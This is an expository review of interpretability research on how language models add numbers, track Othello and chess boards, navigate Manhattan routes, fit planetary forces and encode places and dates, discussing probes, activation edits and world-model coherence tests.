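The researchers checked the graph by interfering with the model. Suppressing the features for the final 6 shut down the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The researchers caution against reading too much into the exact digits. If the model had simply added the remaining digit to itself, suppressing the features for the final 9 would have given 92, but it gave 91.

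Researchers call features such as the one for 6 and 9 lookup tables. The model needs an intermediate step like this for a mathematical reason. A feature adds up its input from each number and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, because both equal 5. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same first numbers and the same second numbers, so their total inputs add up to the same amount, and the feature would have to be active for at least one of them, even though they equal 4 and 6. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore needs input from other features that have already combined particular pairs.

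The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 also works outside written sums. In a list of academic references, it was active where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume came out in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

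When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, and none of them carried a 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. The model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it adds.

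### Two descriptions of one mechanism

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists the clock account as evidence for algorithmic computation and the bag of heuristics as the opposing view. The two accounts conflict less than this suggests, because a neuron that responds to a wave in the sum will look like a heuristic when its activity is plotted. A slow wave will look like a rule about a range, and a fast wave like a rule about remainders. Both accounts draw on studies of GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to the 4,587 most important neurons in GPT-J as combinations of such waves. When they replaced the real inputs with the modelled ones, GPT-J kept about 75% of its performance.

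A lookup table can also be built from a helix. Suppose a neuron receives waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 from each number, all shifted so that they peak when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. For 36 + 59, each of the six waves is at its peak of 1, so they total 6. The next-highest total, from endings such as 8 and 9, is only 3.5. A neuron with a threshold of 5 would therefore respond only to 6 and 9, acting as one entry in the lookup table.

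Researchers still disagree about how language models add two numbers. The clock account says that models rotate the circles they use to represent numbers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found tables for particular pairs of inputs, and swapping one table for another changed the answer as expected. That is more direct evidence than anyone has for rotation in a language model. So there is good evidence that models store numbers as a helix, but not yet that they add them by rotation. Some of Haiku's features, such as those for numbers that begin with 95, don't fit the helix's waves either.

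This evidence counts against answer retrieval. If the model had stored 95 as the answer to 36 + 59, suppressing part of the first number might have made it fail, but would be unlikely to change the last digit while leaving the tens digit right. The model does retrieve smaller facts, such as that 6 + 9 ends in 5, which many people have also memorized. There are 100 pairs of last digits and 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, so storing only last-digit facts requires far less memorization. Interpolation between examples fairly describes the path that estimates the sum's size, since numbers close to 36 and 60 give a sum close to 92, but not the path that finds the last digit.

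Template retrieval fits better, because the model applies the same stored pieces to new values in sums and reference lists. But it is hard to find where the template came from. Textbooks demonstrate column addition with carrying, and Haiku describes that method when asked to explain, but it uses another one to add. Kambhampati's remark that models probably aren't learning the algorithm is right about the school algorithm in this case, but it doesn't follow that the model copied its own method from anywhere.

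### Longer numbers

Most of these experiments used numbers that fit into a single token. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. Long numbers take several tokens in any model. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes earlier work that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that read a three-digit number as one token.

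Errors in long sums also suggest that models work on columns of digits. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that two kinds of mistake account for a large proportion of these errors. In one, the model shifts the digits of one number a few places left or right before adding. In the other, it carries a 1 when a column adds to 9, or fails to carry when a column adds to 10. Some models also produced answers far too long, sometimes by thousands of digits.

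If a model adds by estimating the carry, we would expect it to fail more often when a column adds up to 9 or 10. We would have no particular reason to expect this if it recalled the most similar sum in its training data. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that when a model gets a carry wrong, its activations lie near the boundary between two neighbouring digits, whereas in other errors they are more scattered. *Close enough?* attributes off-by-one errors in ten-digit sums to noise that pushes the carry signal over such a boundary. So the model seems to represent the carry as a quantity that can be slightly too high or too low, whereas in column addition it is either 0 or 1.

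The fuzzy carrying in language models is not an unavoidable result of the transformer design. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a transformer to add whole numbers with many digits. They verified its complete algorithm, including the rare cases, and report no known way that it fails.

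## Board positions inside transformers trained on games

A list of the moves in a board game doesn't show the board, so a player has to work out where the pieces are to add a legal move. This makes games a good test of whether a network forms a world model, because researchers can calculate the true position after every move and look for it in the network's activations.

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed testing models on chess with prompts alone. For example, a prompt can end with the square a piece is moving from, and researchers can check whether the model continues with a square the piece can reach. The predicted moves suggested that the models tracked the board, but couldn't show what form the tracking took. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues therefore looked inside a network. They chose Othello, which has simpler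 rules than chess but still allows far too many games for a network to memorize.

### Why the last move doesn't give the position

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, along a row, column or diagonal. All the discs it encloses then change colour.

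The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens at E3, the white disc on E4 is between black discs on E3 and E5, so it turns black. If White replies at F3, the same disc is on a diagonal between white discs on F3 and D5, so it turns white again. Black can then play F4, because E4 is between F4 and the black disc on D4. But if White had replied at D3, E4 would have stayed black and F4 would be illegal.

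A disc can change colour many times in this way, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board. The last move shows where the newest disc is, but the colours of the other discs depend on earlier moves.

### Othello-GPT and its internal board

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was an arbitrary token, so the input didn't indicate that B4 is next to C4, that discs have two colours, or that they flip. On held-out games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

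To check whether the network was memorizing games, the researchers trained another copy on data that excluded every game opening at C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the copy's error rate was only 0.02%. Some positions from the missing games can also arise after other openings, but the network was trained only on moves, not positions, so stored games can't explain the result.

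Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than their 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

A probe with a hidden layer can do some computation itself, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the probe, not the network, computed the board position. The control with an untrained network makes this less likely, because that network also preserves some information about the moves, but the probe couldn't compute the board position from it.

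Editing the activations gave stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted them until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish its prediction. If the network uses the internal board, it should predict moves that are legal in the edited position, even though the input moves are unchanged. The researchers counted an error for each illegal move among the top predictions and for each legal move missing from them. Judged against the edited position, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The researchers had to repeat the edit at several layers, because after a single edit the next layer restored the disc's original colour.

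In another 1,000 cases, the researchers edited the board into positions that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No stored game leads to such a position, so the network can't have retrieved its answer from one. Interpolation between similar games doesn't explain the result well either, because a blend of them should hardly change when one disc does, but the network's predictions changed as the rules require.

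### Mine and yours instead of black and white

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the linear probes failed because Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This suits a network that predicts both players' moves, because the same rules then work for either colour.

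Suppose the activation along some direction is +1 when the disc on E4 belongs to the player about to move, and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Then +1 means a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's turn. To recover the colour, a probe has to, in effect, multiply this value by another that represents whose turn it is. A probe with a hidden layer can do this, unlike a linear probe.

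When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read squares as mine, yours or empty, they were right on up to 99.6% of them. Linear probes for black, white or empty reached only 75%. The new probes also made editing much simpler. To change a square, the researchers added one vector to the residual stream at each layer:

x′ = x + α · d

Here x is the residual stream, d is a direction such as "E4 is mine", and α sets how far to move x along d. They also found a direction that marks discs the latest move flipped, and subtracted it to undo a flip. The table gives the average number of errors, measured against the edited board.

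| Edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc's owner in the second half of a game | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Undo a flip from the latest move | 1.69 | 0.49 |

These results largely settle the worry about the hidden-layer probe, since a linear probe has little capacity to work out a board by itself.

High accuracy could still be misleading if most discs keep the colour they started with. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), an audit of probing experiments, compared the linear probe for mine, yours or empty with a baseline board on which no disc ever flips. The probe was 99% accurate and closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so the network does track flips. The audit also looked at games in which a player had no legal move and had to pass, which the list of moves doesn't mark. The network's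 prediction was still legal 98.67% of the time after a pass, which suggests that it doesn't identify the player just by whether the number of moves so far is odd or even.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) found that the separate probes for each square of the internal board share a structure in which the square and the disc's owner are distinct parts. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) checked for a second copy of the board. They removed the probe's directions at one layer and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, no better than guessing among three options, compared with 99.4% before the removal.

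The network doesn't always seem to need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, it often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing the internal board still changed the predictions in the second half of the game, so the network probably uses both the board and simpler cues.

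### Chess and larger models

Random games are unusual training data, and Li and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on about 110,000 games between human players. This version predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and even the best probes misclassified 9.4% of its board squares. Networks may form clear internal boards only when trained on random play, or this version may have had too few games to learn from.

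Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two language models on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The larger model had 16 layers and 50 million parameters, and read the games one character at a time. 99.8% of its moves were legal. In a sample of 100 games it played, by the tenth turn every game had a sequence of moves that did not appear in the training data.

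The chess probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Linear probes were right 99.6% of the time, against 74.7% on an untrained network. To test whether the model used this board, Karvonen found a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece from the residual stream. Without the edit, 40.5% of the model's moves were legal on a board missing that piece, because the model usually tried to move the missing piece. The edit raised this to 92.0%. It also blurred the model's representation of where other pieces were, which may explain some of the remaining failures.

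Karvonen also found that the model estimates how good the players are. A linear probe could distinguish players with chess ratings below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Adding a vector for high skill made little difference in normal games. But in games that began with 20 random moves, it raised the model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. One explanation is that the model is trained to predict the players' moves, and random openings look like poor play, so it predicts more poor moves even though it could play better.

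Larger and more varied models can learn Othello too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. With the full set of random games, the models' error rates were below 0.1% for predicting one move and about 3% to 6% for predicting two. They then aligned the models' internal representations with one another and found them highly similar. The abstract reports alignment accuracies of up to 99%, but the highest in the results is 97.2%. Yuan and Søgaard call this similarity considerably stronger evidence for an internal board than earlier work provided, which seems overstated because the alignment compares the models only with each other, not with the true board. Models that shared the same mistaken representation would also score well. The alignment also used models trained on only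 20,000 games.

Othello-GPT and Karvonen's models could use all their capacity for a single game. Games are a tiny part of the text a general language model has to predict, so tracking a board accurately improves its overall predictions much less.

### A bag of heuristics in Othello-GPT

The probes and edits show that Othello-GPT has an internal board, but they don't show how it computes the board from the moves or its predictions from the board. In 2024, researchers examined both steps and concluded that the network probably uses a bag of heuristics, which is also how Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in language models.

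Working out which squares are empty is easy, because a square stays occupied once someone has played on it. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note from the project, traces this computation to first-layer attention heads that pass information about earlier moves to later positions. Nanda and colleagues could read which squares were empty with 98.9% accuracy directly after those heads.

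The owners of the discs are harder to work out. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes one of the network's rules. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is reasonable because a new disc at the edge of the board often captures the discs beside it. But A4 might have been legal because of a different line, in which case B4 or C4 could still belong to the player about to move. When the rule gives the wrong owners, the network takes more layers to reach the correct ones.

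The team also saw the network's estimates for individual squares rise and fall from layer to layer, as one would expect if it were adding up the outputs of many unreliable rules. But they had worked out only one such rule in detail, and said they couldn't rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm.

The team had more evidence about the step from the board to the legal moves. A move is legal if a line of the opponent's discs starts next to the empty square and ends at one of the player's own. There are 1,036 such patterns on the whole board, and between 15 and 18 of them can make a move on any given square legal. The team found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns with an F1 score above 0.99 across 60,000 positions. The F1 score is 1 only when a neuron is active in all the right positions and no others. Neurons in the fifth to seventh layers that each promote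 a single move cover 75.2% of the patterns at this threshold. Including neurons that promote several moves and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raises the coverage to 90.6%.

"Heuristic" is a misleading word for these neurons, because a pattern of this kind always makes the move legal, whereas the rule about A4 can be wrong. The neurons amount to the definition of a legal move, written out case by case instead of once for every square and direction. The network predicts an illegal move 0.01% of the time, while a short conventional Othello program would never do so. The team suggested that these errors might come from rare positions the network's rules handle badly, but hadn't tested this. If the rules are at fault, the errors more likely come from the step that works out which player owns each disc than from these neurons.

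Singh and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2024 report, automated the search for these rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a flowchart that predicts the neuron's activity in at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

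Singh and colleagues also tested individual patterns. For each square, they picked two lines that could each make a move there legal and disabled the neurons for one of them. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of positions where that line made it legal, and in 1.5% of positions where the other line did. Away from the centre of the board, the figures were 7.7% and 0.76%. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe. But in most positions the move kept much of its probability, and the researchers concluded that they had not found all the mechanisms involved.

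One candidate is a more general way of calculating flips. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, studied rules that check whether a certain number of discs in a given direction need to flip before the line reaches a disc of the other colour. Singh and colleagues describe these rules as circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move, which their trees can't capture.

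### Why a fixed number of layers favours rough rules

Othello-GPT can't follow a game as a person does, by updating the board after every move and starting from the updated board next time. Each layer of a transformer can read only what earlier layers have computed at previous positions in the text. If the network finishes the board for move 20 at its sixth layer, only the seventh and eighth layers can use that board at move 21, and by then the network should already have finished the board for move 21. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight.

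According to a comment on the 2024 report, this may explain the rough rules. Calculating exactly which discs a move flips requires knowing who owned them just before the move, which depends on all the earlier flips. A component that calculated flips exactly would need its own earlier results as input, but the network can't feed them back in. It has to work from unfinished information, for example by producing an estimate that is probably right, which later layers can correct.

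The commenter makes a similar point about the separate neurons for each pattern. A transformer has to check every square in a single pass, so even a general rule for legal moves would need a copy for each place where it might apply. Storing each pattern separately may take no more neurons than that.

On this account, partly reliable rules may be the best design available to the network, and they would be weak evidence about whether training can find better algorithms when the architecture allows them. The argument against move-by-move updating of the board is persuasive, but other exact methods may exist. The commenter had considered only briefly how to set the weights by hand, and thought computing one half of the board before the other might be possible but wasteful. The 2024 team suggested training networks of different sizes, because Othello-GPT is large enough to store a great many rules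 and a smaller network might have to find a more compact method.

### Having a board and computing it

The bag of heuristics is consistent with the claim that Othello-GPT has an internal board, because the heuristics together produce a board that is correct on more than 99% of squares, and changing that board changes the network's moves. Further tests are needed to determine whether the board is coherent enough to count as a full world model.

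Othello-GPT's internal board changes with every move, but the network largely recomputes it each time from the list of moves instead of revising the board from the previous move. This matters for how the network is described, because Beckmann and Queloz take it as evidence that a language model can continuously update an internal representation as the situation changes.

The template-retrieval view is compatible with the network's rules. Each is a small stored procedure that the network applies whenever its conditions hold, much like the lookup table for 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But as with modular addition, the training data contained no method to copy, so the network must have built any templates during training.

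## Whether a decodable state is a coherent world model

Probes and edits show that Othello-GPT has an internal board and uses it to predict moves. But a network can use a state inconsistently. Two Othello games can reach the same position through different orders of moves, and a network with a coherent internal board should then predict the same legal moves in both.

Accurate predictions don't establish that a model has a coherent world model either. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified version of Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 represents nothing about the board. Yet if the columns hold 1,000 discs each, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

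### Two routes to one junction

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. They study worlds that work as a deterministic finite automaton, a finite list of states with rules for which moves are legal in each state and where each move leads. For a taxi, the state is its current junction and destination, and the moves are turns. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two distinct states of a minimal automaton, at least one sequence of moves is legal from one state and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, so checking only the next move can miss the difference.

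Suppose two taxis leave the same corner for the same destination. One goes east and then north, and the other goes north and then east. Both arrive at junction J, and from there the same continuations are valid for both. The sequence-compression measure tests whether the model accepts the same continuations after either route. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The test samples 30 continuations that the model accepts after the first route and checks whether the model also accepts them after the second. The pair scores 1 if the model accepts all 30, and 0 otherwise.

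The sequence-distinction measure uses routes that end in different places. Suppose a third taxi goes east twice and ends at junction K. Some continuations, such as north, north, west, are legal from J but not from K. Suppose there are four of these, not counting longer ones that extend them. If the model accepts three of the four from J and rejects those three from K, its recall is 3/4. If it also distinguishes the junctions by two continuations that don't distinguish them on the real map, only three of its five distinctions are real, and its precision is 3/5.

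### A street map of Manhattan

For the main experiment, the researchers used the start and end points of 2014 New York taxi rides and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. They trained three transformers on routes written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes under simulated traffic, and the third from random walks.

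The models navigated well. On origin and destination pairs absent from training, 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. The table compares the models on the older tests and the new ones. Its last column gives the share of valid routes when the researchers replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn 10% of the time.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Junction read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
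|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

Replacing 1% of turns with detours reduced the shortest-route model's rate of valid routes from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were detours, and 74% of the time when three quarters were.

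The random-walk model had more training data than the others, but that is probably not the main reason it did better. The model trained with simulated traffic was much larger than the shortest-route model and was trained on about ten times as many routes, yet it scored no better overall. Random walks show what happens after almost any turn, including bad ones, whereas efficient routes contain no examples of recovering from a mistake.

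The measures also somewhat underrate the models trained on efficient routes. A model can represent a turn as legal and still give it a probability below 1% because an efficient route wouldn't include it, and this lowers the model's recall. These low probabilities don't explain the poor compression scores, though, because the shortest way from a junction to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi reached the junction.

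Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each model's routes. Their program followed each route on the real map and added a false street only when the model made an illegal turn, choosing the one that let the route continue the longest. Even for the random-walk model, the resulting map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers over other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. This control doesn't cover a model that represents the streets correctly but sometimes misrepresents its own position, which might also produce long false streets.

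The random-walk model's compression score depends heavily on the 1% threshold. In a smaller set of tests with a 0.01% threshold, the model scored 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on recall. These scores are close to those of a consistent map, although Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model is incoherent at every threshold they tried. At 0.0001%, compression rose to 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11, because the model accepted nearly everything. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticizes this sensitivity and proposes testing models with adversarial sequences instead, which requires no threshold.

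The shortest-route model gives mixed evidence about the retrieval view. It found routes between new pairs of places, which seems to count against answer retrieval, but many of those routes may lie inside longer ones from training, because any stretch of a shortest route is itself a shortest route. Interpolation between familiar routes would also explain why the model collapsed after a detour. The random-walk model's recovery from detours is much harder to explain that way.

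### Othello and seating puzzles

The same tests suggest that Othello-GPT has a coherent internal board when it is trained on random games. That version scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall, and 97% of its games stayed legal throughout when 10% of its moves were replaced. The version trained on human games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures, and only 5% of its games stayed legal at the same replacement rate. These low scores, like its weaker probe results, could be due to either human play or too few training games.

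General language models did worse on a puzzle about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 0.21. The best score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 110B, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 0.40. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the result may not hold for newer ones. The result does show that a model can solve a puzzle without consistently tracking which arrangements remain possible.

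### From orbits to forces

A consistent model of one task may still be useless for another. Kepler predicted the positions of planets by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applied to problems Kepler's description couldn't address. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

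Their method, the inductive-bias probe, tests a network's tendency to generalize in one way when its examples would allow several. The researchers fine-tune the network on a small dataset in which the answers depend only on the true state, then examine its predictions for new inputs. They repeat this with many such datasets. If the network organizes its inputs by that state, its predictions should depend on the state too.

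They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary motion. On unseen solar systems, it explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which follows the law

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The force predictions were poor. The researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and none was Newton's. A simple predictor that averaged the two most similar known cases, and had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, led to the correct law every time.

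This comparison favours the simple predictor because the transformer had to work out the masses from the orbits. A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, and the simulation left out the pull between planets. To reduce this problem, Vafa and colleagues included two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so only the distance still varied within an orbit. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. It did no better, and its predictions fitted F ∝ m₁/eʳ. So the missing masses probably don't account for the whole failure.

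A smaller test used three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were given a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Their answers were mostly poor. But the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, so the test measured whether the models could recognise Newton's law in unlabelled data, and it covered only five solar systems. It is weak evidence about how well these models do when the prompt states that the problem involves gravity.

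### What carries over in simple games

For worlds with a finite number of states, the researchers gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled examples. They then calculated two scores:

respecting state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

They rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions carry no information about the state. The simplest world was a line of five positions on which a walker moves left or right or stays put. A transformer trained on such walks always predicted a legal move, but scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates an internal state after every token, scored 0.78 and 0.92. This fits the earlier point that a transformer can't revise a state step by step over a long sequence.

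In Othello, training on games seemed to give the transformer no advantage. It scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Vafa and colleagues suggest that training a network to predict the next move leads it to group boards by their legal moves. The transformer trained on games distinguished two boards less well when they allowed the same moves (0.46) than when they didn't (0.63). Grouping boards this way is enough to predict legal moves, but it loses some information about the board.

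But their other results suggest that the network keeps more information about the board than these scores imply. When they fine-tuned it to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had never trained on games. It also did better on two questions about where Black's discs were. Learning random labels for whole boards is an unusual task, and a network that fails at it can still have information that helps with more natural questions.

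### Three standards for a world model

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) observes that there is no agreed standard for deciding whether a language model has a world model, and that different tests can lead to different conclusions. Much of the disagreement about these experiments comes from three standards:

- **A used state.** Researchers can read the situation from the activations, and changing it there changes the output.
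- **A consistent state machine.** The model treats histories that lead to the same situation alike and tells different situations apart.
- **A transferable theory.** The model has a compact account of how the situation works, which helps it with new tasks.

The table applies them to the networks above. A dash means that the experiments described here didn't test the point.

| Network | Used state | Consistent state machine | Transferable theory |
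|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | Yes | Yes | Partly, in a similar network |
| Othello, human games | Mostly decodable | No | – |
| Taxi, random walks | Decodable | Partly | – |
| Taxi, shortest routes | Decodable | No | – |
| Planetary orbits | – | – | No |

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sets a demanding standard for world models. Her essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, which rises from a look-up table of stored answers through a static map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the moving planets) to a simulator that can answer questions such as what would happen if the sun were heavier. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell (2025) accepts that Othello-GPT uses its internal board, which she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove. But she thinks nobody has shown that its model of the game is abstract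 or efficient to use. If the model is a bag of heuristics, she thinks it resembles Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions by piling circles on circles, and she doubts that it could adapt to a 10 × 10 board.

The philosopher David Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that Kepler understood something about orbits, even though Newton understood more. On this account, a network that predicts orbits without Newton's law may still understand them a little, as long as it isn't just memorizing. Freeborn's test for memorization is partly one of compression:

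L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

L(D) is the length of the data written out in full, L(H) is the length of the rule the network has learned, and L(D | H) is the length of what the rule leaves unexplained. The network's predictions should also stay the same under changes that don't matter. The shortest-route taxi model fails this part of the test badly, because its predictions change with the route taken to the same junction. Freeborn expects many networks to fall between the extremes and have what he calls fractured understanding, in which they capture real patterns, but in pieces that work locally and have little to unify them.

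Freeborn's description fits Othello-GPT better than a simple yes or no. The network is almost perfectly consistent in how it treats the game, but much of its known machinery consists of separate rules for particular squares and lines. A network with a large enough set of learned rules can pass the consistency tests, so passing them doesn't show that a network has found a compact algorithm.

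## How language models encode places and dates

Othello-GPT computes each board from the moves in its input. A general language model also has to represent fixed facts, such as where Lisbon is or when Dante died, and it learns many of these from passing mentions. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for such facts inside Meta's Llama-2 models and tried to "extract an actual map of the world".

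### Reading coordinates from Llama-2

They collected six sets of names. Three contained places such as cities, lakes and buildings. The others contained historical figures with their years of death, songs, films and books with their release dates, and New York Times headlines with their publication dates. They ran each name through the model, recorded the residual stream at its last token, and fitted a linear probe by ridge regression:

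Ŵ = argmin over W of ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY

Each row of A holds the activations for one name, and the same row of Y holds its true latitude and longitude, or its date. W holds the weights that turn activations into coordinates. The λ term penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize its training examples. For new names, the probe's predictions are AŴ, and Gurnee and Tegmark scored them with

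R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that gives every place the average coordinates scores 0. An R² of 0.91 means that the probe's total squared error is 9% of what guessing the average would produce. The table gives the scores on held-out names, 60% of the way through each model's layers.

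| Data set | Names | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

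Probe accuracy rose steadily over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer did little better than linear ones. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, so the model seems to recall the location whether or not the prompt asks for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name made the probe less accurate, and writing the name in capitals had a similar but smaller effect.

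### Maps from word statistics

Researchers recovered maps from text long before large language models existed. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, used paragraphs from three American newspapers to measure how similar the contexts of 50 US cities were, then placed cities with similar contexts close together on a plane. The correlation between this arrangement and the real map was 0.53 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.43 for the Los Angeles Times and 0.28 for the New York Times. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, did something similar for Middle-earth with Tolkien's novels. These maps had no orientation because, as Gatti et al. (2022) point out in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, the word statistics couldn't distinguish a map from one with north and south reversed.

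Gurnee and Tegmark considered such results weak and limited to a few hundred well-known cities. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, therefore ran Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on two of their data sets, using static word embeddings in place of Llama-2's activations. A static embedding gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it, and no network processes the name in context. Barenholtz also tested vectors for Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places or people with the same name. The table compares them on the held-out names that have an article vector.

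| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error | R² for year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

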